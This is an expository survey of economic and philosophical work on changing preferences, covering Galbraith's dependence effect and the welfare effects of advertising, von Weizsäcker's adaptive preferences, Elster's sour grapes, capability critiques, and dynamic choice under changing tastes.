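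The problem with this reply is that a person can freely adopt a value she would never have adopted without an advertising campaign. Suppose one adult in ten wants a certain watch before its maker advertises it, and three in ten want it afterward. The campaign has created a want in a fifth of adults, even though most people took no notice of it.

Rothbard also argued on practical grounds that a firm that knows people want a cleanser they don't have to rub will find it cheaper to make one than to persuade them that cleansers ought to be blue. If firms could create whatever demand they needed, he added, they would not spend so much on market research, and they would never go bankrupt. Elsewhere in the book, he quotes his teacher Ludwig von Mises, who pointed out that no advertising could have saved the candlemakers from the electric bulb. These are good reasons to doubt that producers can sell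 anything they like, but they don't show that producers create few wants, since a firm can also use market research to find out which new wants would be easiest to create.

Rothbard disputed the suggestion that rich people no longer gain much from goods. He replied that people still work for their last $1,000 of income when they could take more leisure. But the man in Galbraith's example, whose demons make him want silk shirts, would work for them too. His effort would show that he wants the shirts now, which Galbraith never denied.

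Rothbard raises a harder problem for Galbraith, who gives no standard for separating created wants from legitimate ones. Galbraith's remark about the hungry man suggests drawing the line near subsistence, but then the desire for novels would count as created, just like the desire for tailfins. Without a standard, nobody can say how much of a country's output his conclusion covers. Rothbard also points out an inconsistency. Galbraith wanted the government to invest in education, partly for its effect on people's literary and artistic demands, yet he didn't discount those demands as created by the government.

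### Redistribution and consumer sovereignty

Two recent defenders of Galbraith answer the question about a standard in different ways. Douglas (2016), in *Contrived desires, affluence, and welfare*, reads Galbraith as arguing for redistribution, although Galbraith said he mainly wanted more public spending. The economist A. C. Pigou had argued for moving wealth from the rich to the poor on the ground that the poor would gain more satisfaction from it than the rich would lose. Critics replied that nobody can prove how one person's satisfaction compares with another's.

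Douglas thinks the dependence effect removes the need to weigh one person's satisfaction against another's. Suppose a rich woman spends her last $1,000 on something she wants only because of a campaign, and would be no worse off without it. If the government taxes away that $1,000 and gives it to a poor man who needs a coat, he gains and she loses nothing. In practice, a tax would probably also deprive her of some things she really wants, so we would still have to compare the two people's satisfaction, though on a smaller scale.

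This argument requires a contrived want to be a kind of mistake about what one prefers. Someone who truly enjoys Jane Austen has made no such mistake, so Hayek's example no longer counts against Galbraith. Rothbard's point about adopting one's own values is also weaker, because people can adopt a value by mistake. But Galbraith's second premise becomes a stronger claim, that people in rich countries are often wrong about what they prefer. This reading also brings him surprisingly close to Stigler and Becker, who allowed for advertisements that give buyers false beliefs without changing their tastes.

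In *A reappraisal of Galbraith's challenge to Consumer Sovereignty*, Chirat objects that Galbraith did not hold this view. Galbraith believed that all wants are products of social life, so he did not rely on true preferences underneath them. Chirat reads him as attacking consumer sovereignty, the principle that economists should judge social outcomes by individuals' preferences. Galbraith proposed replacing it with a ranking of wants by urgency, on which a first house matters more than a second car. If Chirat is right, Hayek was wrong to suppose that Galbraith valued only wants that arise from within the individual.

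On Chirat's reading, the cautious conclusion survives both replies, because preferences that producers helped to form are a poor independent test of what producers do. Galbraith didn't think firms control consumers completely. He later wrote that firms need only bring consumer behaviour broadly into line with their intentions. But somebody then has to decide which wants are urgent, and economists had adopted consumer sovereignty to avoid deciding that. In *Consumer Sovereignty in the Digital Society* (2024), Chirat argues that online advertising based on people's behaviour strengthens the dependence effect.

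### Whether firms advertise too much

An economist can criticise advertising without deciding which wants are urgent. In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) assumed that advertising changes tastes. They judged the outcome by people's tastes before the advertising and again by their tastes after it, and found that firms advertise too much by either standard.

Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, a long survey of the subject, sets out their reasoning for a monopolist, a firm with no competitors. Let the firm sell Q units at price P. Each unit costs c to make, and each unit of advertising, A, costs k. Let V(Q) be what the goods are worth in money to their buyers, according to whichever tastes the economist has chosen as the standard. The firm's profit Π and social welfare W are

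Π = PQ − cQ − kA

W = V(Q) − cQ − kA

The price does not appear in W because buyers lose whatever the firm receives. A little more advertising changes the two quantities by

dΠ/dA = (P − c) × dQ/dA + Q × dP/dA − k

dW/dA = (V′ − c) × dQ/dA − k

where V′ is the worth of one more unit to buyers. People go on buying until one more unit is worth just what it costs, so V′ equals P. Strictly, this holds for tastes as they were before the extra advertising. But a very small increase in advertising changes tastes only very slightly, so it makes almost no difference whether the economist uses the old tastes or the new ones. Putting P in place of V′ gives

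dW/dA = dΠ/dA − Q × dP/dA

A firm that has chosen the most profitable amount of advertising gains nothing from a little more, so dΠ/dA is zero and

dW/dA = −Q × dP/dA

The welfare effect is minus the quantity sold times the rise in price. If advertising raises the price, society would be better off with slightly less advertising.

Suppose a firm sells 40 coats a week at 60 each, and each coat costs 20 to make. One more poster costs 40 a week and raises what people would pay for a coat by 1. The firm raises its price by 0.50 and sells an extra coat every two weeks. Each week it takes in 30 from the extra sales and 20 from the higher price, and spends 10 on making coats and 40 on the poster, so it breaks even. Its customers lose 20 a week because they pay 0.50 more for each of the original 40 coats. By their old tastes, the extra half a coat a week is worth about 0.40 less than they pay for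 it, and by their new tastes about 0.10 more, but both amounts are very small compared with the 20 they lose.

Dixit and Norman's complaint differs from Galbraith's. They count the extra half a coat as a benefit to society, since it costs 10 to make and is worth about 30 to its buyer. The harm comes from spending 40 on a poster for a net gain of 20. If the economist instead used the tastes people had before the firm advertised at all, the loss would be larger, because buyers would already be paying more for some coats than they were worth by that standard. Dixit and Norman also examined markets with a few competing firms and with many, and found that the case against advertising became stronger.

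The monopoly result assumes that the firm always charges its most profitable price, that each coat costs the same to make, and that nobody in the advertising business earns more than the resources are worth. It also assumes that buyers gain nothing merely from wanting the coats more, and that advertising raises the price. Bagwell reports mixed evidence on the price effect from markets with several firms, and if the price fell instead, the same formula would imply that more advertising is desirable.

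Fisher and McGowan (1979), in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, rejected this last assumption. They argued that economists should compare what buyers get from the goods before and after the advertising, including any extra pleasure or prestige. In the example, each of the 40 coats is now worth 1 more to its wearer, a gain of 40. Customers lose 20 through the higher price, which leaves them 20 ahead. Since the firm breaks even, society gains the same 20. The firm advertises too little because it captures only part of the benefit.

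Dixit and Norman knowingly left this gain out. If the poster has changed people's tastes, adding the 40 means judging their position before the poster by one set of tastes and their position after it by another. The man with the demons would make the same mistake if he woke with a new passion for shirts he already owned and concluded that he had become richer. But if people always valued prestige and the poster has given their coats more of it, their tastes have not changed and the 40 is a real gain. Sales figures will be the same whether the poster changed people's tastes or added prestige to their coats.

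Shapiro (1980) pointed out a different gap, which appears with more than one consumer. Suppose a shop has one lamp, for which Anna would pay 60 and Ben would pay 40. The shop charges 50 and Anna buys it. If an advertising campaign raises what Ben would pay to 80, the shop charges 70 and Ben buys it instead. Ben values the lamp 20 more than Anna does by the new tastes, a gain Dixit and Norman miss because they look only at the total sold. But he values it 20 less than she does by the old tastes, so the choice of standard matters after all.

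Other critics started from Stigler and Becker's household model, in which tastes don't change. Len Nichols used it in 1985 to argue that a monopolist advertises too little if more advertising would not raise its price. Hochman and Luski responded in 1988 by re-examining his other case, in which firms compete perfectly to supply the commodity that households want. They and Nichols disagreed about how a market works when tastes are constant. An economist who thinks advertising changes tastes would first have to reject this shared model.

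Including the direct effect of advertising in a measure of welfare can make advertising look worse. Goddard (1996), in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, discusses a study of Australian meat advertising by Alston, Chalfant and Piggott, who included this effect. They found a loss to consumers more than ten times as large as Dixit and Norman's method gives. The difference was enough to turn a net benefit to society into a net loss. Goddard adds that people with fixed incomes can buy more of one good only by buying less of another, so a study of a single product is likely to give a biased answer.

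### Three views of advertising

Bagwell sorts economists' accounts of advertising into three views. On the persuasive view, which Bagwell attributes to Galbraith, advertising changes tastes. On the informative view, people learn from advertising what is for sale, where and at what price. On the complementary view, which Stigler, Becker and Murphy took, tastes are fixed and advertising makes a product worth more to people. The coat maker's poster, which costs 40 a week, could fit any of the three.

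| View | What the poster does | Change in price | Effect on the firm | Effect on buyers | Effect on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | Makes people want the coats more, with no benefit to them | +0.50 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Informative | Brings in one new buyer a week, who values a coat at 80 | None | 0 | +20 | +20 |
| Complementary | Gives each wearer prestige worth 1 | +0.50 | 0 | 40 − 20 = +20 | +20 |

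Economists who hold the persuasive view expect advertising to do further harm over time by reducing the competition established firms face. Loyal customers put up with higher prices, and a new firm has to spend heavily to win them away. In the 1960s, economists at Chicago argued that advertising instead pushes prices down, because searching for goods takes time and people who learn about rival sellers from advertisements can switch more easily.

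Much advertising contains no facts, but Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that even this kind can inform people. Efficient firms with good products gain the most from extra customers, so advertising is a sign of a good buy. Consumers don't have to work this out, because those who simply buy what they see advertised will tend to get the better products. But Bagwell notes that if bad products are cheaper to make, their makers may gain more from each new customer and advertise more.

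The complementary view, like Fisher and McGowan's argument, implies that a firm may advertise too little, because some of the benefit goes to buyers. The view is as hard to test as other models with constant tastes. It also applies best when people choose to see the advertisements, since nobody compensates people who dislike one they did not choose, such as an advertisement on a passing bus.

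## Judging welfare by preferences that adapt to circumstances

Dixit and Norman could judge advertising by both people's old tastes and their new ones because the verdict was the same. In other cases the verdicts often differ. People who have lived somewhere or gone without something for long enough tend to become content with it, and their old and new preferences favour different arrangements. Economists who follow what Cowen calls preference sovereignty, the norm of judging policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, then have no rule for choosing between the two sets of preferences.

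Von Weizsäcker thinks that economists can go on judging welfare by preferences, provided that preferences change conservatively, shifting in favour of whatever a person currently has. He calls such preferences "adaptive". The philosopher Jon Elster starts from the same tendency and concludes that the modest wants of people who have had little cannot justify giving them little. He uses "adaptive" for preferences that weaken, without the person's awareness, because an option is out of reach. He also calls these preferences "sour grapes", which distinguishes them from von Weizsäcker's.

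### Preferences that follow consumption

Von Weizsäcker describes a person by the baskets of goods she might consume, the preferences she might have, and a rule for how her preferences change with what she consumes. If she keeps consuming the same basket x, her preferences settle on ρ(x), which he calls the preferences induced by x. In his simplest version, the "class-room model", this takes one period, so this month's preferences are the ones last month's basket induces.

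Her preferences are adaptive if the following holds for any two baskets x and y:

if she prefers y to x under ρ(x), then she prefers y to x under ρ(y)

The same must hold for "likes at least as much as". If her preferences are adaptive, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. The definition allows a Berliner who would rather stay, but is moved to Paris anyway, either to come to prefer Paris or to go on missing Berlin. Fixed preferences satisfy the definition trivially, so von Weizsäcker regards his theory as a generalisation of the standard one.

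The Berliner who would rather stay raises the same problem as the two baskets, A and B, where a person prefers whichever one she is used to. Von Weizsäcker asks whether she could get from A to B through a series of smaller steps, preferring each new basket to the previous one while she is still used to the previous one. He calls such a series an improvement sequence. If improvement sequences lead from A to B but never from B to A, he is willing to call B better.

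This only works if improvement sequences never return to where they began. Von Weizsäcker gives an example in which they do.

| Basket she is used to | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

Each row is a consistent ranking, and her preferences are adaptive. For example, when she has A she prefers B to A, and she still does once she has B. But she will move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and welcome every move. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, quote a writer's childhood fantasy of a landscape that changes shape as one walks, so that one can get between any two points without going uphill. An economist who counted each of her moves as progress would have to say that she makes endless progress, even though she keeps returning to A.

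### Ruling out circles

Von Weizsäcker's Theorem 1 gives conditions under which adaptive preferences rule out such circles. Continuity requires that a clear preference survive a small enough change in the baskets or in the person's tastes. Non-satiation requires that she always prefer a basket with more of everything she now consumes. Regularity requires that if two different tastes give different indifference curves, which join baskets a person likes equally well, through the same basket, those curves meet nowhere else. With more than two goods, the theorem also requires that if she can improve from x to y and then from y to z, some mixture of x and z can replace y as the intermediate step. The theorem does not apply to the three baskets in the table because there are no other baskets between them.

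The general proof is long, but he gives a short one for a special case. Suppose we can measure a person's happiness on a single scale even as her tastes change, and that she is happiest with any basket once she is used to it. She starts at 10. A move she welcomes takes her to 12, and getting used to the new basket takes her to 13. The next move takes her to 15, and so on. Her happiness never falls, so she cannot return to the basket that gave her 10. No such scale could fit the woman in the table, because she returns to A, and the scale would have to give her a higher number there than when she started.

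In a second version of the model, where preferences change gradually, he also assumes that a person's well-being with a given basket never falls while she is getting used to it, and that circles are already impossible in the classroom version.

Theorem 2 assumes that there are no circles, along with continuity, non-satiation and one new condition. The new condition is that what a person ends up buying on a given budget does not depend on her initial tastes. Under these assumptions, there is a fixed function V such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y. The proof is based on her long-run purchases. If she settles on one basket when she could have afforded another, an improvement sequence leads from the second to the first. Since there are no circles, her long-run choices are consistent, and an older theorem about consistent choice then guarantees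 that V exists. It also follows that her preferences are adaptive.

V looks like the utility function of someone whose tastes never change, and von Weizsäcker calls it a quasi-utility function. It represents which baskets the consumer could reach by steps she would accept, not how happy she is or what she wants at any given moment. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, presented the same idea as a concept of progress. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, summarized the two theorems as follows: improvement sequences are free of circles if and only if preferences are adaptive. This summary leaves out some assumptions, since the "if" relies on regularity and the "only if" relies on long-run purchases that don't depend on the starting point.

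### Coffee and tea

He illustrates the theory with two goods, which could be coffee and tea. Let z be the number of cups of coffee a person buys for each cup of tea, w the ratio she is used to, and p the price of coffee divided by the price of tea. Her demand is

z = b × w^μ × p^(−1/γ)

where b is her general leaning towards coffee, μ is the strength of habit and 1/γ is how strongly she responds to price at first. If μ is 0, her tastes are fixed. In the long run she is used to what she buys, so w equals z, and solving for z gives

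z = b^(1/(1−μ)) × p^(−1/(γ(1−μ)))

With von Weizsäcker's values γ = 2 and μ = ½, and with b = 1, the ratio of coffee to tea is the square root of w/p at first and 1/p in the long run. Suppose she spends 40 a month and every cup costs 1, so she buys 20 of each. If the price of coffee falls to 0.25, she buys about 53 coffees and 27 teas in the first month. As she gets used to drinking more coffee, she wants still more, and she settles at 80 coffees and 20 teas. The elasticity of her response doubles from ½ to 1 as her habits adjust.

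The same numbers give a simple rule for which baskets she will accept. She prefers a new basket to the one she is used to whenever

old coffee / new coffee + old tea / new tea < 2

| She is used to | Somebody offers | Sum | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 coffees, 20 teas | 80 coffees, 10 teas | 0.25 + 2 = 2.25 | No |
| 20 coffees, 20 teas | 40 coffees, 14 teas | 0.5 + 1.43 = 1.93 | Yes |
| 40 coffees, 14 teas | 80 coffees, 10 teas | 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9 | Yes |
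| 80 coffees, 10 teas | 20 coffees, 20 teas | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | No |

She refuses to go directly from 20 and 20 to 80 and 10, or directly back. But she will go from the first basket to the second in two smaller steps, which raise V, in this case coffees multiplied by teas, from 400 to 560 to 800. No number of steps will bring her back, because every offer she accepts raises V.

Whether 80 and 10 is therefore better for her depends on an assumption von Weizsäcker calls the Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, people who can choose between staying where they are and going through a series of improvements prefer the improvements, even though they know their wants will change along the way, as long as they expect never to return to where they started. He considers this a weak assumption and says it is the only place where he compares one set of preferences with another. I think "weak" understates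 its importance, because without it V shows only which moves are possible.

A coffee drinker who expected both offers might turn down the first because she doesn't want to become someone who drinks 80 coffees a month.

### Someone who always wants what she lacks

Suppose another drinker's tastes move the other way, so that she values one cup of whichever drink she has had less of lately as much as three cups of the other. She is used to 20 coffees and 10 teas, so tea is the scarce drink, and her basket is worth 20 + 30 = 50 coffees to her. Somebody offers her 10 coffees and 15 teas instead, worth 10 + 45 = 55 coffees, and she accepts. Once she is used to the new basket, coffee is the scarce drink, and the basket is worth 30 + 15 = 45 teas. She then accepts an exchange for 12 coffees and 10 teas, worth 36 + 10 = 46 teas. She welcomed both exchanges, but she now has eight fewer coffees than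 she started with and the same amount of tea. If a friend then gives her eight coffees, she is back where she started after three improvements.

Von Weizsäcker's own example is a man who sells his piano for €500, misses it, and buys a similar one for €700. He argues that such tastes are unlikely to last, because traders would make a living by exploiting people who had them. The victims would eventually learn, and over the much longer run natural selection would have worked against them. Munro and Sugden, whose 2003 theory resembles his, assume that there are no circles and justify this by the same threat of exploitation. Von Weizsäcker instead derives the absence of circles from adaptive preferences.

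The argument shows that such people have good reason not to act on every new want, but it doesn't show that the wants go away. Von Weizsäcker also cites more direct evidence, such as people's tendency to value a mug more once they own it, and to buy more of a good the more they have bought of it before. He points out that parents who make a child practise the piano are counting on the child to like playing later. But he also counts as evidence cases in which people stay with a product because they own the equipment, know its quality or would find it costly to switch. Where people do seem to want a change, as when they eat fish after several days of meat, he measures consumption over a longer period, so that the alternation disappears. These choices make his hypothesis easy to confirm, and much of the evidence for it would look the same if nobody's underlying wants had changed.

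### Elster's fox

Elster objects to how some preferences form. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, explains that Elster distinguishes a thin theory of rationality, which takes preferences and feasible options as given, from a broad one, which also covers whether the beliefs and preferences themselves are rational. The fox's choices in the fable of the sour grapes are consistent, so any irrationality lies in his beliefs or preferences, which only the broad theory covers.

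In a 1982 essay that became part of *Sour Grapes*, Elster asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the test of a just arrangement if the arrangement may have shaped those wants. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, because the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so because he is convinced that he can't have them. The 2016 preface to *Sour Grapes* separates two objections to utilitarianism. First, if people's wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, and utilitarianism couldn't help choose between policies. Second, satisfying an adapted want isn't good enough, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

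Von Weizsäcker has an answer to the first objection. He assumes non-satiation, meaning that people always want more of what they already consume, so there is always something to improve. They need not want goods they have never had, so the fox fits his theory fairly well. The fox may turn down grapes offered alone, but he will accept them if they come with a few more of the berries he already eats. If he then acquires a taste for grapes, by V he may well be better off with them. On this theory an economist could criticise the fox's exclusion without asking why he disliked grapes.

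Elster thinks a utilitarian needs to know how people's wants were formed as well as how satisfied they are. His main historical example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Historians have long argued over whether it raised or lowered workers' standard of living, and Elster adds the possibility that wants grew faster than the means to satisfy them. Suppose a village weaver earns 10 shillings a week and thinks 11 would be plenty, while his grandson earns 15 in a factory town and thinks a decent life takes 25. The grandson has more but is more frustrated, so a utilitarian might conclude that industry made the family worse off. Elster replies that this doesn't follow if the weaver wanted so little because so little was possible. The same figures would count against industry if the weaver had formed his modest wants freely.

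That history is hard to establish, and Elster spends much of his effort distinguishing sour grapes from learning and from deliberate character planning. A woman who comes to prefer the city after moving there from the country, but prefers the country again when she returns, has merely adapted each time. If she has lived in both and prefers the city wherever she is, she has probably learned something. Elster doesn't object to the deliberate character planning of the Stoics and Buddhists. He thinks sour grapes tend to make people devalue what they can't have, while a planner can learn to value what is within reach. The couple who can't afford to live by the sea might take up hill-walking without ever coming to think that seaside towns are dreary.

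Elster offers a test for some cases. If a nun is free to leave her convent and wants to stay, her preference can't be the product of having no choice. But when someone lacks an option, the test can't show that this is why she doesn't want it. A person who can't get oysters may dislike them anyway, and we would need to know what she would want if she could have them.

### People who report contentment with little

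Amartya Sen applied this concern to poverty in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), arguing that someone who is hungry, ill and badly housed may still score high on happiness or on satisfied desires if she has learned to be realistic about what to want. His evidence included a survey of Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows in that part of India were generally a very deprived group.

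The survey is good evidence against measuring how people are doing by their own reports, but weaker evidence that deprivation changes what people want. The widows may have wanted good health as much as anyone, and either expected so little of it that they didn't think of themselves as ill or saw no point in complaining.

Sen proposes looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. This changes the idea of adaptation somewhat. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes Elster's version as an unconscious response to the pain of wanting what one can't have, which makes it a claim about a process. Writers on capabilities worry about people whose sense of well-being is higher than their circumstances warrant. Applying that idea requires deciding how much well-being given circumstances warrant, which Elster's definition doesn't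 require.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum defends a list of central capabilities, including health and bodily safety, that governments should secure for everyone, whether or not people ask for them. She describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were badly undernourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but didn't regard their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to talk about their situation. They then pressed local officials for water and electricity. Unlike the fox in the fable, who wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, these women had apparently never wanted anything different. But if they had always wanted to be healthy and simply learned what bad water does, this was a derived preference change, one that followed from a change in their beliefs. An economist who judges welfare by informed preferences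 would then have agreed, even before the programme, that they needed clean water.

Nussbaum also discusses Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for many years. The men earned more and could go on to skilled work, which women could not, and she didn't protest. The philosopher H. E. Baber replied in *Adaptive Preference* (2007) that a case like this needs no special theory of damaged preferences. Suppose that a skilled job is worth 10 to Jayamma, her present job is worth 4 and being out of work is worth 0. If a protest has one chance in ten of winning her the skilled job and will otherwise get her sacked, its expected utility is 1, so she does better to keep quiet. She still prefers the skilled job to her present one, so an economist who judges by her preferences can say that she would be better off with it.

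Serene Khader agrees that deprived people often make reasonable trade-offs. A woman may eat last because her place in the household depends on it, and Khader warns that outsiders who see only a distorted preference will overlook this trade-off. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she still calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in bad conditions, and the person would probably give it up in better ones.

 

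Khader wants development workers to find out which preferences these are by talking with the people concerned. Offering them alternatives would help too. Jayamma's behaviour at the kiln could mean that she was making the best of a bad deal or that her wants had shrunk. If she was making the best of a bad deal, she would take a skilled job as soon as somebody offered it at no risk, whereas she would hesitate if she had come to want less. *Three analyses of sour grapes*, which compares three formal models of the phenomenon, treats the difficulty of telling such cases apart as a general one about how a person's decisions in different situations relate to one another.

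### Whether later approval is evidence

If preferences are adaptive, people's approval of a change afterwards is very weak evidence that it was good for them, though supporters of the change often cite it. When people wanted the change beforehand, they will by definition approve of it later. When they didn't want it, they may well come to approve of it whether or not it was good for them. The coffee drinker won't want to go back if somebody forces her from 20 and 20 to 80 and 10, or from 80 and 10 to 20 and 20. Regret would be more informative, since people with adaptive preferences don't regret a change they wanted unless they have learned something.

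Von Weizsäcker relies on later approval more than this allows. He praises entrepreneurs who launch products that most people would have rejected in advance, and he counts such a product as an improvement if people then buy it in large quantities. But by his own theory V should be the test, and large sales don't show whether customers have moved up or down in V. He makes better use of later approval when he explains stability, because a society that regretted each decision as soon as it had carried it out would never get anything done.

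Elster could object to V as well. The arithmetic is the same if the coffees become thousands of pounds a year and the teas become free evenings a month. A worker who earns 20 thousand and has 20 free evenings would refuse a job with 80 thousand and 10 evenings, but she gets there through two promotions, which together double V, and doesn't want to go back. Elster would want to know whether she could have refused the second promotion and kept the job she had, and whether she stopped caring about her evenings because she had lost them.

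Von Weizsäcker thinks an economist should leave such questions alone. He compares a choice to a vote in a secret ballot, which counts whatever the voter's reasons were. In his view, part of freedom is not having to show that one's preferences have a respectable origin. This is a strong reason not to overrule people, but a weaker reason to treat their contentment as proof that they have been well served, and Elster's argument is mostly about whether contentment proves that. One can respect Jayamma's decision not to protest and still think that the kiln treats her badly.

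### Getting stuck

Theorem 2 assumes that a person's long-run purchases don't depend on where she started, but von Weizsäcker concedes that they may. He has a similar theorem for that case, but it covers only two goods and allows people to settle on a choice that is best only among similar options.

This happens in the coffee example if habit is stronger, with μ at 1.5 instead of 0.5. Suppose tea costs 1, coffee costs 0.80, and the drinker has 40 to spend. If she starts with more than four coffees for every five teas, she will drift towards drinking only coffee, about 50 cups of it. If she starts below that ratio, she will drift towards about 40 cups of tea. V is now the square of the coffees plus the square of the teas, which is 2,500 for the coffee drinker and 1,600 for the tea drinker. An improvement sequence leads from tea to coffee, but halfway along it the tea drinker would need about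 28 cups of each, which cost about 51, more than the 40 she has. She could borrow the money and repay it later, but more likely she will try a little coffee, find that she likes it less than tea, and stop.

Von Weizsäcker suspects that countries get stuck in this way. Britain, Germany and Switzerland pay for health care in quite different ways, and he thinks voters in each country would reject the other two systems. He guesses that the three systems differ in V. If so, two of the countries could improve, but we can't tell which two from how satisfied their citizens are. He also gives smoking as an example, and suggests that an advertisement is illegitimate if it keeps people in a worse resting place they would otherwise have left.

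### Judging by opportunities or rules

Some economists have tried to avoid the problem by not using preferences to judge outcomes. Robert Sugden proposes in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) that people are better off when they have more options, whatever they turn out to want. By this standard, keeping the fox from the grapes makes him worse off regardless of what he thinks of them, because it takes away an option. Sugden also showed that competitive markets do well by this standard even if people's preferences are unstable or incoherent, because traders profit by offering whatever people are willing to pay for.

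The drawback is that the criterion often gives no answer. When the price of coffee fell from 1 to 0.25, the drinker could still afford everything she could afford before, so she was better off. Suppose the price of tea also doubles to 2. She can now buy far more coffee than before but can no longer afford 20 of each, so neither set of options contains the other. Von Weizsäcker's method still counts her as better off, because she will settle at 80 coffees and 10 teas, which raises V from 400 to 800.

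Christian Schubert raised a different objection in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015). Sugden's "responsible person" accepts whatever her past and future selves choose as her own doing, so she never wants fewer options. Schubert thinks this leaves out too much of people's psychology. A gambler who asks a casino to turn her away, for example, is responding sensibly to uncertainty about what she will want next week. Schubert doubts that people deciding together how to live would all accept the responsible person as their model.

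Viktor Vanberg, who works in the tradition of constitutional political economy, considers an economic order legitimate if the people living under it would voluntarily agree to its rules. On his view, economists needn't measure how satisfied people are with the results. But people's preferences among rules can adapt too. For example, the British, the Germans and the Swiss would each presumably agree to the health system they already have.

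Malte Dold makes a related criticism in *Endogenous preferences*. He argues that Vanberg mainly wants people to have good information, and underestimates how many other things shape their preferences. Von Weizsäcker (2017) goes further in *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy*, arguing that people's influence on one another's preferences is legitimate only if there is competition, so that nobody has a monopoly of persuasion. Dold replies that competition is an external condition, and that people also need the inner capacity to make use of it. He wants economists to care about people's freedom both to satisfy their preferences as they evolve and to reflect critically on those preferences and on their surroundings.

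Dold's second freedom is close to what Elster thought the fox lacked. It is harder to observe than a budget or a set of rules, and an official deciding whether a contented person has reflected enough could easily make the mistake Baber describes. Jayamma, for example, may have thought about her position more carefully than anyone who studied her, and concluded that she had nothing to gain by complaining.

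## Planning when a choice will change what one wants

The gambler who asks a casino to turn her away expects to want something next week that she doesn't want now. Economists' formal work on plans like hers goes back to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), which considers people whose preferences change merely because time passes.

Suppose a woman can have a bonus of 60 in week 5 or one of 80 in week 6, and she divides a reward's value by one plus the number of weeks she must wait. Today the smaller bonus is worth 60/6 = 10 to her and the larger one 80/7, or about 11.4, so she plans to wait for the larger. When week 5 arrives, the smaller bonus is worth 60 and the larger one 80/2 = 40, so she takes the smaller. Strotz showed that people can generally avoid such reversals only if each further week of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion.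 If she instead took off a fifth for each week, the larger bonus would be worth 64 to her in week 5 and the smaller one 60, and because the ratio between them would be the same today, she would prefer the larger bonus both times.

Strotz thought that a person who foresees her own change of mind has two sensible responses. She can precommit, arranging things now so that she will have to keep to her present plan. If she can't, she can choose the best of the plans she will actually follow. Shefrin (2025) notes that economists who speak of changing utility functions usually mean that people appear to change their minds over time, as procrastinators do.

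### Hammond's potential addict

Sometimes the choice itself causes the change. Peter Hammond (1976), in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice*, imagined someone who is thinking of trying an addictive drug. He first decides whether to try it. If he does, he later decides whether to stop or carry on. He would most like to try it and then stop, but trying it will make him want to carry on. With some invented numbers, his position looks like this:

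| Course of action | Value to him before he tries the drug | Value to him afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Never try it | 6 | 1 |
| Try it and stop | 8 | 3 |
| Try it and carry on | 0 | 7 |

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now without allowing for the change in his preferences. He tries the drug intending to stop, because he values that plan at 8. At the second decision, he values carrying on at 7 and stopping at only 3, so he carries on, which he originally valued at 0.

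A sophisticated chooser starts from the second decision and works backwards. He predicts that he would keep taking the drug once he tried it, so he treats trying it as worth 0. He never tries it and gets 6.

A resolute chooser tries the drug and then stops as planned, even though by then he would rather continue. This outcome is worth 8 by his original preferences. The sophisticated chooser could get nearly as much by precommitting. For example, he would pay a clinic any amount below 2 to keep him away from the drug after the first dose.

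Edward McClennen, who defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), argued that people who can carry out such plans do better than people who have to rule them out. His case is good in this example, because trying the drug and then stopping beats never trying it by both the old preferences and the new ones. But once the man has tried the drug, he can no longer choose never to have tried it. He has to choose between 3 and 7, and McClennen needs to explain why a plan the man made under his old preferences should outweigh what he wants now. A defender of resolute choice can reply that making the plan gave the man a reason to keep to it, much as a promise would.

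The difficulty is smaller if the man's underlying values haven't changed. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks the atheist probably still has his old values and fear is making it harder for him to act on them, whereas economists often describe temptation as a temporary change of preference. Pettigrew's view would explain why tempted people feel torn. If the drug user's 7 is an urge of this kind, he can stop without going against anything he values.

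Naive and sophisticated choosers don't always behave differently. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which both choose the same spending plan, which someone whose tastes never changed could also have chosen.

Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers all rank outcomes by their present preferences. Naive choosers overlook their later preferences, sophisticated choosers work around them, and resolute choosers resist them. Giving present preferences this priority seems right for someone who expects heroin to change what they want, but less obviously right for someone who expects to develop a love of family life.

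### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit's best-known example of precommitment involves a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to lose his ideals as he gets older. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse consent even if he later asks for it, which he does in middle age.

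Normally, a person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit thinks the wife may reasonably believe that her husband can't release her, because she made the promise to the young man he used to be. Similarly, Pettigrew says, he could not release his own father from a promise his father made to his mother.

Parfit's explanation rests on a view of personal identity he set out in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). He held that a person's identity over time consists in physical and psychological continuity, including links of memory, belief and character, which can be stronger or weaker. When these links are weak enough, we may think of the older person as a different self.

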